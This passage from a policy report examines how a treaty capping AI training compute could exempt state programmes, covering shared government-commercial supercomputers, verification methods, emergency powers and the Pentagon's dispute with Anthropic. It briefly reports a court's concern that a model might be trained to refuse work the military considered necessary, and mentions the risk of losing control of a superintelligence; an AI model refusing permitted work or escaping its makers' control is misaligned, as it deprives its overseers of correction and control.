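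### The Manhattan Project as a test

The Manhattan Project relied on contractors at least as heavily as any of these designs for an AGI project. DuPont designed, built and ran the plutonium production complex at Hanford in Washington State, and the government covered its costs and paid it a fee of one dollar. A subsidiary of Union Carbide operated K-25, a plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that enriched uranium for a bomb. The University of California managed the Los Alamos laboratory, employed its scientists and bought their supplies, though few university officials knew what the laboratory was for.

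Hardly anyone would call the atomic bomb a private product, because the government owned the sites, paid for the work and kept the uranium, the plutonium and the weapons. General Leslie Groves of the Army Corps of Engineers chose the sites and the contractors, set the timetable and could overrule the managers. Under today's rules for attributing conduct to a state, which were developed later, the army would count as a state organ and the contractors as working under its direction. When General Electric replaced DuPont at Hanford in 1946, the government's plutonium programme continued with the new company's staff.

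American law did not treat the contractors as part of the government for every purpose. In *United States v. New Mexico* (1982), the Supreme Court held that companies working at federal nuclear sites had to pay state taxes because they were separate from the government. Under a treaty that relied on each party's domestic law, the operator of a nuclear weapons laboratory could therefore count as private.

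An AGI project would probably be harder to classify than the Manhattan Project, because private companies already own the chips, employ the researchers and hold the best models. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) puts the annual cost of the wartime project at about 0.4 per cent of GDP, or $100 billion today. That is a third of what Harris and Harris expected the cloud companies to invest in 2025. Companies have even begun to support the government's work. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that companies including Nvidia, OpenAI and Google are putting $2.4 billion of AI tools and computing credits into a consortium for the mission.

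Who holds the finished product might also differ. Aschenbrenner notes that companies make components for nuclear weapons but may never possess a complete one, and he calls his own proposal "unprecedentedly privatized" by comparison. Official language does not help distinguish the two arrangements. In February 2025, when private companies were doing almost all the training, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) criticises this comparison for misdirecting policy.

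### How centralisation would empty an exemption

Suppose a treaty capped training at 10^26 FLOP but exempted state programmes. The United States could merge its leading developers into one government project and legally use ten times as much compute to train a model. The cap would then apply only to the companies outside the project, which would be the least likely to reach it. Hastings-Woodhouse observes that a government project could buy or claim so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. China could respond in the same way, and neither country would be violating the treaty.

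A centralised project could pass all three stability tests from the start of this report. An act of Congress would make its status clear, other governments could read the act, and changing it would take another vote. But an exemption for the project would still fail, because it would cover the most capable training in the country. The tests measure only whether an exemption stays within its limits, not whether those limits are in the right place.

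The exempt model might not stay with the state either. Situational Awareness predicts that the companies in the project will turn to civilian uses once the initial danger has passed, much as Boeing built bombers for the air force and then used the technology for the 707 airliner. Boeing still had to build the airliner, but a company that received a copy of the weights could start selling the model almost immediately. Drafters would need a rule on who may receive an exempt model, or a private company could acquire a model it could not lawfully have trained.

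If the treaty bound only state projects, governments would instead have an incentive to leave training to companies, guard the buildings, vet the staff and buy the finished model. The September accord suggests that this would suit the current American administration. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the accord's terms for the companies as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

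China may already have something similar. Harris and Harris cite reports that DeepSeek, a private Chinese developer, made some employees hand in their passports, that local officials told recruiters to stop approaching its staff, and that potential investors had to go through the provincial party committee first. They take this as a sign that Beijing is making superintelligence a national priority. None of it is evidence that officials direct DeepSeek's training runs, so those runs would remain private and exempt under the effective control test.

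### Whether the race defeats itself

All these designs assume that the United States should try to build AGI first. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the usual reasons for racing but argue that they are reasons not to race. The case for a race assumes that superintelligence, defined as AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. If so, a rival that saw the United States about to succeed would have good reason to attack the data centres. A system able to defeat the world's armies would also be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it, and a race would leave them less time to learn how to control it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge would have enough power to overthrow their own democracy.

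Katzke and Futerman therefore reject the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. They describe a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too. In their illustration, both states get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual order, their printed table reverses those last two numbers, but the argument needs them this way round.) If p is the probability that the rival holds back, a state does better by holding back when

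10p > 2p + (1 − p)

which is true whenever p is above 1/9. Verification would only have to make each side about 11 per cent confident in the other. The figure depends heavily on the invented payoffs, though. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the threshold would rise to one half, and a government that thinks it can win safely will see the choice that way.

Whatever the right numbers are, an exemption for state projects would make p harder to estimate. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that satellites could see. But under the exemption a huge government data centre would be legal, so a rival that found one could no longer conclude that the other side had violated the agreement.

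Harris and Harris reply that no national-security professional they interviewed takes cooperation with China or Russia seriously. They point to Russia's violations of a treaty on medium-range missiles and to China's unexplained nuclear build-up. They say any agreement would need technical checks that don't depend on trust, and that such checks are years away. They also argue that rivals are just as likely to sabotage private developers as a national project. This last point is a fair answer to the charge that a government project would provoke an attack, but not to the broader argument against racing, which applies whoever does the training. A lack of trust is also a reason to inspect state projects more closely.

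### The case for an Apollo programme

Chessen and Martell also want a large national effort, but they want it to be open and civilian, like the Apollo moon programme. They expect AGI to be a general-purpose technology rather than a single wonder weapon, so they think the country that applies it most widely will gain the most. Their programme would pay for education, safety research, shared data, new power stations and approaches to AI that companies neglect. They fear that a secret military project would destroy public trust, just as the link with weapons damaged nuclear power. They also fear it would push China into a contest to build data centres and power plants, which China excels at building.

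Supporters of a closed project answer that openness would give China the results. Harris and Harris believe that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company, and Aschenbrenner argues that no private company could keep them out without the government's help. Chessen and Martell think it is too late to keep the basic knowledge secret, because it has been spreading around the world since 2017. But they also want to protect expensive models from theft, so their programme would probably keep the weights of its best models secret.

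An exemption for state programmes would cover an Apollo-style training run as well as a secret military one, because NASA, like the army, was part of the government and relied on contractors. Limiting the exemption to military programmes would exclude the civilian project, but it would also give governments an incentive to choose the secret, military version that Chessen and Martell warn against.

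## Computing facilities that serve government and commercial training

A government can train a large model on computers it shares with companies. It can rent time on a company's chips, or let a company pay for part of a government supercomputer and use it for commercial work. If a treaty exempted state programmes, inspectors would have to classify each job on a shared machine, because they couldn't classify the whole facility as state or private.

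### How several customers share one machine

The land, building, chips and power supply can each have a different owner. A government might lease land to a property developer, which puts up a building and rents it to a cloud company. The cloud company then installs chips and sells time on them. The electricity may come from the grid or from a power station that another company runs next door. None of these owners has to know what the customers are training.

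Scheduling software divides the chips among the customers. On a supercomputer, a user requests a number of nodes (computers that often hold four or eight AI chips each) for a length of time and names the project account to charge. The scheduler queues the job until enough nodes are free, then runs it and records the node-hours it used. Two customers can run jobs side by side on different nodes or take turns using the whole machine. The scheduler's log is the best record of who used the chips, but it lists accounts, and an account holder may be working for someone else.

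How much the operator can see depends on the facility. At NCCS, a computing centre at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, staff and authorised vendor employees with administrator rights have access to all the data. Under the login notice at OLCF, the Oak Ridge facility that runs the laboratory's leading supercomputers, officials may monitor, copy and disclose anything users do, even to foreign authorities. That wording would allow the Energy Department to show a customer's job to treaty inspectors but would not require it to.

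Commercial cloud companies usually promise their customers more privacy. A company knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, but the customer can encrypt its files. Some recent chips can also shield data from the company while a job runs.

### The Energy Department's shared supercomputers

The best-documented split of computing power between government and companies is on Lux, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge. In October 2025 the Energy Department formed a $1 billion partnership with the chipmaker AMD to build Lux and a later machine, Discovery. According to IEEE ComSoc's *US Department of Energy forms $1 billion AI supercomputer partnership with AMD* (2025), a repost of a Reuters report, the department hosts the computers, the companies provide the machines and the capital, and both sides share the computing power.

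OLCF operates Lux, which has just over 4,000 AMD chips. Half of its 3.5 million node-hours a year go to the Genesis Mission. The other half is for paid use. AMD uses some of it for its own development and testing, and offers some to public or private partners.

The smallest contract is for 175,000 node-hours over six months, enough to run 3,200 chips for 18 days. Each chip can perform up to 5 × 10^15 operations a second in the 8-bit arithmetic that some developers use for training. At 40 per cent of that speed, the contract provides about 10^25 FLOP, ten times the ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose. Over a year, each half of Lux could supply about 10^26 FLOP, as much as the training run in the running example uses.

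Neither half is clearly governmental or private. Burt reports in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (2026) that 157 of the more than 340 members of the Genesis Mission's consortium are private companies. AMD also offers to help researchers who have funded projects identify work that is ready for Lux. A company's engineers could therefore be involved in a job on the mission's half, and a public body could buy time on the other half.

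Arena Physica has announced a project that is hard to classify as government or commercial training. The company makes models that predict electromagnetic fields and plans to train its next one on Lux with AMD. EconoTimes' *Arena Physica Plans Heaviside Training on AMD-Powered Lux* notes that the company hasn't disclosed its access arrangement. Its previous model had only 350 million parameters, so no proposed ceiling would affect it, but a frontier developer could also keep its access arrangement private.

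It is also unclear who owns the chips in Lux. OLCF tells its users that all its computers are US government property, but the official who spoke to Reuters said the companies would provide the machines. Both statements could be true if the companies transferred ownership on delivery. Discovery, due in 2028, should be easier to classify, because the department is acquiring it under what Electronics360 calls the older, more traditional procurement model.

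A much larger shared machine, Solstice, will have 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. A smaller one, Equinox, will have 10,000. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025) presents them as part of a "new model" of shared investment and computing power, and says researchers will use them to train frontier models for open science. The department did not say in its announcement who would own the chips or how the partners would divide computing time.

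### Federal land, government clouds and China's network

In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for data centres and to offer federal land for private ones. The order covers AI facilities that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, about as much as a small city uses. The Energy Department chose four sites that month: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. In October 2025 the Air Force offered land at five of its bases. Under these schemes a company leases the land, pays for the building and chips, and sells the computing to its own customers. The government is the landlord, so a treaty that treated everything on a military base as a state programme would exempt commercial training there.

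Government regions of commercial clouds are the opposite case, because public work runs in privately owned facilities. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle run separate data centres or sealed-off systems for American agencies, some of them for secret and top-secret work. In November 2025 Amazon announced plans to spend up to $50 billion adding almost 1.3 gigawatts of capacity to its government regions. Amazon also lets defence contractors and other screened American companies use GovCloud, its unclassified government region, so running there does not prove that a job is the government's. Public research can also run in the ordinary commercial cloud. Microsoft is giving Genesis Mission researchers $40 million in cloud computing and AI credits over three years, according to Burt.

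China is trying to join many such facilities into one national network through a programme named "East Data, West Computing". The government approved the programme in full in February 2022, with eight regional hubs and ten clusters of data centres. It moves computing from the crowded eastern cities to provinces such as Guizhou, Gansu and Inner Mongolia, where land and electricity are cheaper. State-owned telecommunications companies, city governments and private firms all own data centres in the hubs, including large ones owned by Huawei and Tencent in Guizhou.

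The government also wants customers to be able to buy computing time anywhere on the network, partly because many local data centres have stood mostly idle. In 2025 officials were working with the three big state telecommunications companies on a platform that would pool spare capacity and direct jobs to it. If that works, a private developer in Shanghai could train a model on a city government's chips in Gansu through a state company's scheduler, and the army could send jobs the same way. The state would own much of the equipment in both cases, so a test based on who owns the chips would count the private developer's training run as a state one.

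| Facility | Size | Who owns the site and chips | Who can use it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lux | 4,032 chips; perhaps 8 megawatts | Government site; chip ownership unclear | Half Genesis Mission, half AMD and paying users |
| Solstice | 100,000 chips; perhaps 200 megawatts | Government site; chip ownership not announced | Government and industry; split not announced |
| Private centre on federal land | More than 100 megawatts | Government land; private chips | The company's customers |
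| Amazon's government regions | Almost 1.3 gigawatts planned, on top of existing capacity | Amazon | Agencies and screened companies |
| China's eight hubs | Many separate data centres | State companies, cities and private firms | Public and private customers |

The power figures for Lux and Solstice are rough estimates that assume two kilowatts per chip, including its share of cooling and networking.

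### Splitting 100,000 chips between two customers

Suppose a cluster the size of Solstice spends 30 per cent of its time on government jobs and 70 per cent on commercial ones. The computation available in a given period is

FLOP = chips × speed per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that a real job achieves. Assume 2 × 10^15 operations a second, slightly below a Blackwell chip's top speed in 16-bit arithmetic, and a utilisation of 40 per cent. Ninety days are 7.776 million seconds, so the whole cluster provides

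100,000 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP

| Customer | Share of time | FLOP in 90 days | Multiple of the 10^24 limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government | 30 per cent | 1.9 × 10^26 | About 190 |
| Commercial | 70 per cent | 4.4 × 10^26 | About 440 |

If only the government's jobs were exempt, the exempt share of the cluster could still support a training run about 190 times the limit. It could complete the example run in 48 days, using either 30,000 chips continuously or the whole cluster part of the time. Even with chips half as fast and 30 per cent utilisation, the government's share could support a run 70 times the limit.

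The government might instead use its share for thousands of small jobs that each stay under the ceiling, so the total doesn't prove that it did a large run. But an exempt run would need very little of the cluster's time, because the full cluster performs 10^24 FLOP in about three and a half hours. An operator that mislabelled 1 per cent of the cluster's time over the 90 days could hide 6 × 10^24 FLOP of commercial training under the government's exemption.

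Advertised speeds would give a much higher total. Verdict reports a combined 2,200 exaflops for Solstice and Equinox, or 2.2 × 10^21 operations a second, which implies that each chip is ten times as fast as assumed here. HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* cautions against comparing this figure with the usual supercomputer rankings. Chips run faster when they use fewer digits. Lux, for instance, can reach 40 exaflops in 4-bit arithmetic but only 0.3 in the 64-bit arithmetic common in scientific simulations. Inspectors estimating a cluster's capacity would therefore have to state what precision they assumed.

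### What outsiders can observe

Satellite images show the size of a data centre, its cooling equipment and its electrical substation. An analyst can estimate the number of chips from the power supply and confirm the estimate with sales records. Scher and colleagues would combine these methods with reports from owners, intelligence work and surprise inspections. The combined evidence could show that a site has about 100,000 chips and could exceed a training limit within hours.

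Detailed electricity meter readings might also let an observer distinguish training from everyday use. A large training run keeps the chips busy day and night, whereas demand for a chatbot rises and falls with its users' working hours. But the readings would not show whether a training run was for a ministry or a company, because both would draw the same power through the same cables.

### Checking what the chips computed

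To learn more, inspectors have to go inside or rely on data from the chips about how they have been used. Scher and colleagues would first give inspectors ongoing physical access to determine whether the chips were training new models or only running existing ones. Meanwhile, the treaty's members would develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips. Physical inspections could begin with today's technology if governments let inspectors in.

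Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to check individual training runs. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights being trained, and the developer would keep a record of the training data, code and intermediate results. Inspectors could then repeat short sections of the run and see whether the weights matched. An honest developer could prove how it had produced a model without inspectors repeating months of computation. But inspectors would still need some access to the data and code, which is awkward when some of the data is classified.

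*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a more ambitious design. A separate security processor, sealed in with each AI chip, would let others verify what the chip had done and could block forbidden jobs. Rival states would have to trust the processor, so they might design it together, or each might supply its own and have the device lock itself if the two processors gave different results.

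They would also have to check the factories. If inspectors test a random fraction p of the finished devices, the chance that they catch at least one of n compromised devices is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Inspectors who test one device in a thousand have a 63 per cent chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 compromised chips. They would almost certainly detect the 16,000 that a secret training run like the one in this report's example might need. However, they would probably miss a single compromised chip, and Aarne and Petrie note that one may be enough to steal a finished model.

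Commercial chips already have simpler versions of this technology, which can produce a signed statement about the chip and its software. Aarne and Petrie doubt that these products are secure enough for a treaty, because manufacturers rush them to market and design them to resist attackers weaker than a hostile state. TEE.fail, an attack that academic researchers published in October 2025, supports their view. It lets someone with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment steal the server's secret keys and forge signed statements. A government that owns the data centre would have that access. As of 2026, physical inspection is therefore much closer to being ready for a treaty than proof from the chips alone.

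Even a perfect mechanism would not identify the developer that an exemption refers to. If the security processors in the running example worked flawlessly, inspectors would learn that about 16,000 chips had run a certain program on certain data for ten weeks and produced a certain set of weights. The record would be the same whether the ministry had ordered the run or only helped pay for it, because the chips would perform the same operations either way.

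Drafters could require a digital signature on every large job, made with a key registered to a state body or a company. That would make false claims easier to trace, but a signature proves only that someone used the key. A ministry could sign a job designed and directed by a company's engineers, much as a customer on a shared supercomputer can charge another organisation's work to its own account. Inspectors would still need contracts and interviews to find out who directed the run.

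## Emergency powers that can turn a private developer into a state one

Many governments have emergency powers over private industry. Officials may make a company serve the government before its other customers, demand its information or technology, tell it what to develop, or seize its property. If inspectors establish from contracts and staff interviews that a private company directs a training run, their finding can therefore be out of date within a day.

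| Degree of compulsion | What officials demand from a developer | Role that changes hands | Whose run under effective control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Priority | Service ahead of other customers | None | Private |
| Handing over | Test results, or a copy of the model | Keeping the weights, if officials get a copy | Private |
| Direction | A new model, or a retrained one, to an official specification | Directing the run | The state's |
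| Seizure | The data centre or the whole company | Owning the chips, and usually directing the run | The state's, once officials or their appointees are in charge |

### What the Defense Production Act allows

The main American law of this kind is the Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, finds two powers in its central provision. The president may move a government order ahead of other orders, and agencies regularly do this, even for software. The president may also make a company accept a contract, and may allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions national defence seems to require. The government rationed copper and aluminium this way in the Korean War but has seldom used the allocation power since, so nobody knows how far courts would let the government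 take it.

Another part of the Act covers information, and President Biden used it in a 2023 order to make companies report on their training runs, safety tests and protection of model weights. The duty applied above 10^26 operations, the size of the run in the running example, until President Trump rescinded the order in 2025. Reporting on a model is a much smaller demand than handing it over, and officials would probably need the allocation power to get the weights themselves. A company that sells access only through its own servers could object that it doesn't supply weights to anyone.

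The least settled question is whether officials may decide what a company develops. Some agencies believe they can require a company to accept orders for things it doesn't normally make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military appeals court whom Rozenshtein cites, replies that Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant to give them that power. The regulations partly support Baker, because a company may refuse an order for an item it doesn't supply unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

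Rozenshtein applies this to two demands the Pentagon might have made of Anthropic, the developer of Claude. The first is to supply Claude without the restrictions in its contract. Officials could argue that they were ordering the same product on different terms, and Anthropic could answer that the restrictions are part of what it sells. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording on allocation arguably favours the government here. The second is to retrain Claude without its safety training, and only this demand would let the government direct a training run. It would look much more like an order for a new product. The government could point out that the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. But courts have recently been sceptical of agencies that find sweeping powers in vague laws, and the company could argue that its training choices are protected speech.

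The compulsory powers may not be in force. Congress has to renew most of the Defense Production Act periodically, and it lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) gives the next expiry date as 30 September 2026, and the Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a bill that would add five years. In early September the president signed a stopgap law, the Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, which funds the government until 11 December (GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*). It may also have extended the Defense Production Act, but that is unconfirmed. In October, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) described officials still directing money under the Act, but they may be able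 to spend existing funds after the power to compel companies has lapsed.

### The steel seizure of 1952

The original Act also let the president requisition property, but Taxpayers for Common Sense notes that Congress let that power expire in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court had limited what a president can seize without statutory authority.

In April 1952, a few hours before a national steel strike was due to begin, President Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills. Truman argued that a stoppage would endanger the troops in Korea. Sawyer told the presidents of the steel companies to stay on as operating managers for the United States and follow the government's directions. The mills became government operations while keeping the same equipment, workers and managers.

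On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that the seizure was unlawful. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither authorised the seizure. In 1947 Congress had considered and rejected seizure as a way to settle strikes. The Defense Production Act still allowed requisition, but the government admitted that it hadn't met the conditions and complained that the procedure was too cumbersome for the crisis.

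Later courts have relied most on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's will. A president who wanted to seize an AI company today would therefore first look for a statute that authorised it. One candidate is a 1948 law on military service, which allows the government to take over the plant of a company that refuses certain orders for the armed forces. But the law covers orders for "articles or materials", and a court might not accept that a training run is either.

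The ruling came 55 days after Truman's order. The training run in our example uses about 10^25 FLOP a week, so a government that seized the data centre on the first day could finish almost four-fifths of the run in that time. International law would treat that training as the state's, even though the officials had exceeded their authority under domestic law. The company might then get its data centre back with a nearly finished model on it.

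### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The safeguards Anthropic refused to remove were contract terms against using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model. The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, while these terms were in place.

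In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new military platform. The Pentagon wanted a clause that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and AI surveillance, because it thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous killing and existing law was unprepared for AI surveillance. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every Pentagon contract for AI.

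On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. Hegseth said that if Amodei refused, the Pentagon would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, but neither invoked the Act.

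Anthropic then received two letters dated 3 March, each declaring it a supply-chain risk under a different law. Section 3252 of the defence code concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Section 4713, part of a 2018 law on federal purchasing, defines the risk more broadly. *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026) found only one earlier public use of either power, against a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties.

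The company had to challenge the letters in different courts, and the first orders favoured opposite sides. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California blocked Trump's and Hegseth's directives and the Section 3252 designation. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation while it considered the case. The court weighed the financial harm to one company against judges managing the supply of "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). Civilian agencies could therefore use Claude again, while the Pentagon could continue to exclude it. By then the government had also conceded, contrary to Hegseth's announcement, that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Pentagon, according to the law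 firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

The final rulings of the two courts also differed. On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, concluding that officials had punished the company for criticising them in public, in breach of its right to free speech. Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, had warned in a memorandum that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. But undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic can't reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test every new version first. Lin also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March to say that they were "very close" to a deal.

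On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered necessary, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic had no remote switch, but answered that the Pentagon will need new versions of Claude and that Anthropic decides how to train them. The majority also said that good intentions made no difference under the 2018 law, and that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused a contract term, not because of its opinions. It had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

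Judge Karen Henderson dissented. In her view, the 2018 law covers deception and sabotage, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

The government's best argument is about reliability. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-administration America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) objects to the uncertainty when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Even Endrias and Rozenshtein, who expected the designation to fail, call this a real concern, but they reply that the Pentagon could have bought another company's model. The majority's point about future versions is stronger than the memorandum's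 warning about sabotage, but it applies to any company that trains its own models. The Pentagon would answer that the other companies hadn't refused its terms.

By September the Pentagon was close to moving all its classified AI work off Claude, with October as the target (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Lin's ruling against the Section 3252 designation still stood when the appeals court ruled, although Axios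 had expected the government to appeal (Axios 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*).

Neither the threat nor the designations made Anthropic a state developer. Endrias and Rozenshtein saw in Hegseth's approach something close to the beginning of a "partial nationalization" of the AI industry, but they were warning about where the pressure could lead. Officials bought no shares, seized no chips and ordered no training run, so none of the six roles passed to the state. The designations pushed the company further from the state. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning depends on Anthropic's independence, because the majority was concerned that the company, not the Pentagon, would decide how to train the next Claude.

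A successful order under the Defense Production Act requiring Anthropic to drop the contract restrictions would have changed how the Pentagon could use Claude, but not who trained it. If an order had required Anthropic to retrain the model, the retraining would probably have counted as the state's conduct under Article 8, while the earlier training would have remained Anthropic's.

Officials may never need to issue such an order. Rozenshtein observes that Hegseth only had to make the threat credible enough to change the company's behaviour. This dispute became public because Anthropic refused. If a developer quietly retrained its model to avoid a formal order, foreign inspectors would find a private company running its own training, with no documentary evidence that the government had asked for it.

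### China's intelligence and mobilisation laws

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, passed in 2017, requires all organisations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with" national intelligence work in accordance with the law. Article 14 allows the intelligence agencies to ask for that help. The law doesn't define intelligence work. An agency could plausibly use the law to request a company's data or a copy of its model weights, but the law would be hard to read as requiring the company to train a new model.

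The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 goes further, though its strongest powers apply only after a formal decision to mobilise all or part of the country. Local governments may then requisition private materials, facilities and sites when state reserves fall short. Article 55 gives every organisation and individual "the obligation to accept" lawful requisition. The state must return what it takes, or pay compensation if it can't. It may also impose controls on industries such as telecommunications and information networks, and require most working-age adults to serve in support of the armed forces. Together these powers could put a developer's chips, engineers and training plans under state direction within days.

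The law as passed in 2010 allows mobilisation when China's sovereignty, unity, territory or security is threatened. In 2020 legislators added "development interests" to the corresponding list in the National Defence Law. Foreign restrictions on advanced chips might count as a threat to those interests, so mobilisation would not necessarily require a war.

Lawyers disagree about how much the intelligence law adds in practice. Murray Scot Tanner, writing for Lawfare in 2017, argued that it shifted companies' duties from defending against spies to helping China's own spies. In 2018 Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, gave American regulators an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, which held that the law did not oblige Huawei to build secret access into its equipment. Defenders of this reading point to the words "in accordance with the law" and to Article 8, which protects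 the lawful rights of organisations. Li Keqiang, then China's premier, said in 2019 that the government had not asked companies to spy on other countries and would not.

Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, criticised the Zhong Lun opinion for treating the statutes as a real limit on the state. A company that refused a demand from the security services would be unlikely to get a court to protect it. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School thinks foreign critics read too much into Article 7, but also that its wording matters less than they suppose, because officials can press a company in other ways. Both arguments are reasons not to judge a Chinese developer's independence by statutes alone, so for a treaty, the absence of a mobilisation order would be weak evidence that a company was free to refuse.

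Chinese law differs from American law more in its remedies than in its wording. American law also allows compulsion in broad terms, but the steel companies recovered their mills in court and Anthropic won one of its two cases. A Chinese developer might be able to bargain in private, but outsiders would have no comparable court record showing what officials had demanded.

### A change of status in the middle of a training run

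Suppose a treaty caps a training run at 5 × 10^25 FLOP and exempts either state programmes or private firms. A private company begins a ten-week run of 10^26 FLOP. After four weeks, when the company has used 4 × 10^25 FLOP, the government seizes the company, and the same engineers finish the run on the same chips. Whether the run is lawful depends on the point at which the treaty classifies it as state or private.

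| Status that counts | If state programmes are exempt | If private firms are exempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the start of the run | The run must stop after week five | The whole run is exempt |
| At the end of the run | The whole run is exempt | The run passes the cap after week five |
| At each stage separately | Both stages are lawful | The state's stage passes the cap after week nine |

The general rules of attribution favour judging each stage separately, because they assign responsibility for conduct as of the time it happened. Under an exemption for state programmes, the two stages could then produce a model with twice the permitted computation without either one breaking the rule. Under an exemption for private firms, the government would only have to wait another week before the seizure for its own stage to use exactly 5 × 10^25 FLOP and stay within the cap. If the drafters don't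 choose a rule, each party will probably argue for whichever row of the table suits it.

Seizure would not excuse a breach that had already happened. Suppose state programmes were exempt and the company had passed the cap in week six, before the government took over. If the treaty required each party to prevent private runs above the cap, the government might already have failed in that duty. Under Article 13 of the Articles on State Responsibility, conduct is assessed against the obligations in force at the time, so a later change of owner would not make the earlier training lawful. The government would still have the model, though, and would have to delete it only if the treaty or a tribunal's order required it.

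### Good faith and domestic law

Article 26 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires parties to a treaty to perform it in good faith. China is a party to the convention, and the United States, which is not, accepts many of its provisions as customary law. A government that seized a developer, finished a prohibited training run under the state exemption and returned the company within days would have a hard time meeting the good-faith standard.

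Bad faith is difficult to prove when a government can cite a real emergency. In the Anthropic cases, American judges examined much the same events and reached different conclusions about officials' motives. Lin found that officials wanted to make an example of a critic, while the D.C. Circuit found that they wanted a contract term they considered essential. Those judges had internal emails and sworn statements. An international tribunal would probably have less evidence, and the government might classify the rest.

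Article 27 prevents a party from using its domestic law to justify breaching a treaty. An American government could not excuse a prohibited private training run by arguing that the Defense Production Act had lapsed, or that the steel seizure ruling left the president no power to stop it. China could not argue that its mobilisation law required a run that the treaty forbade. Each government would have to obtain the powers it needed to comply before joining.

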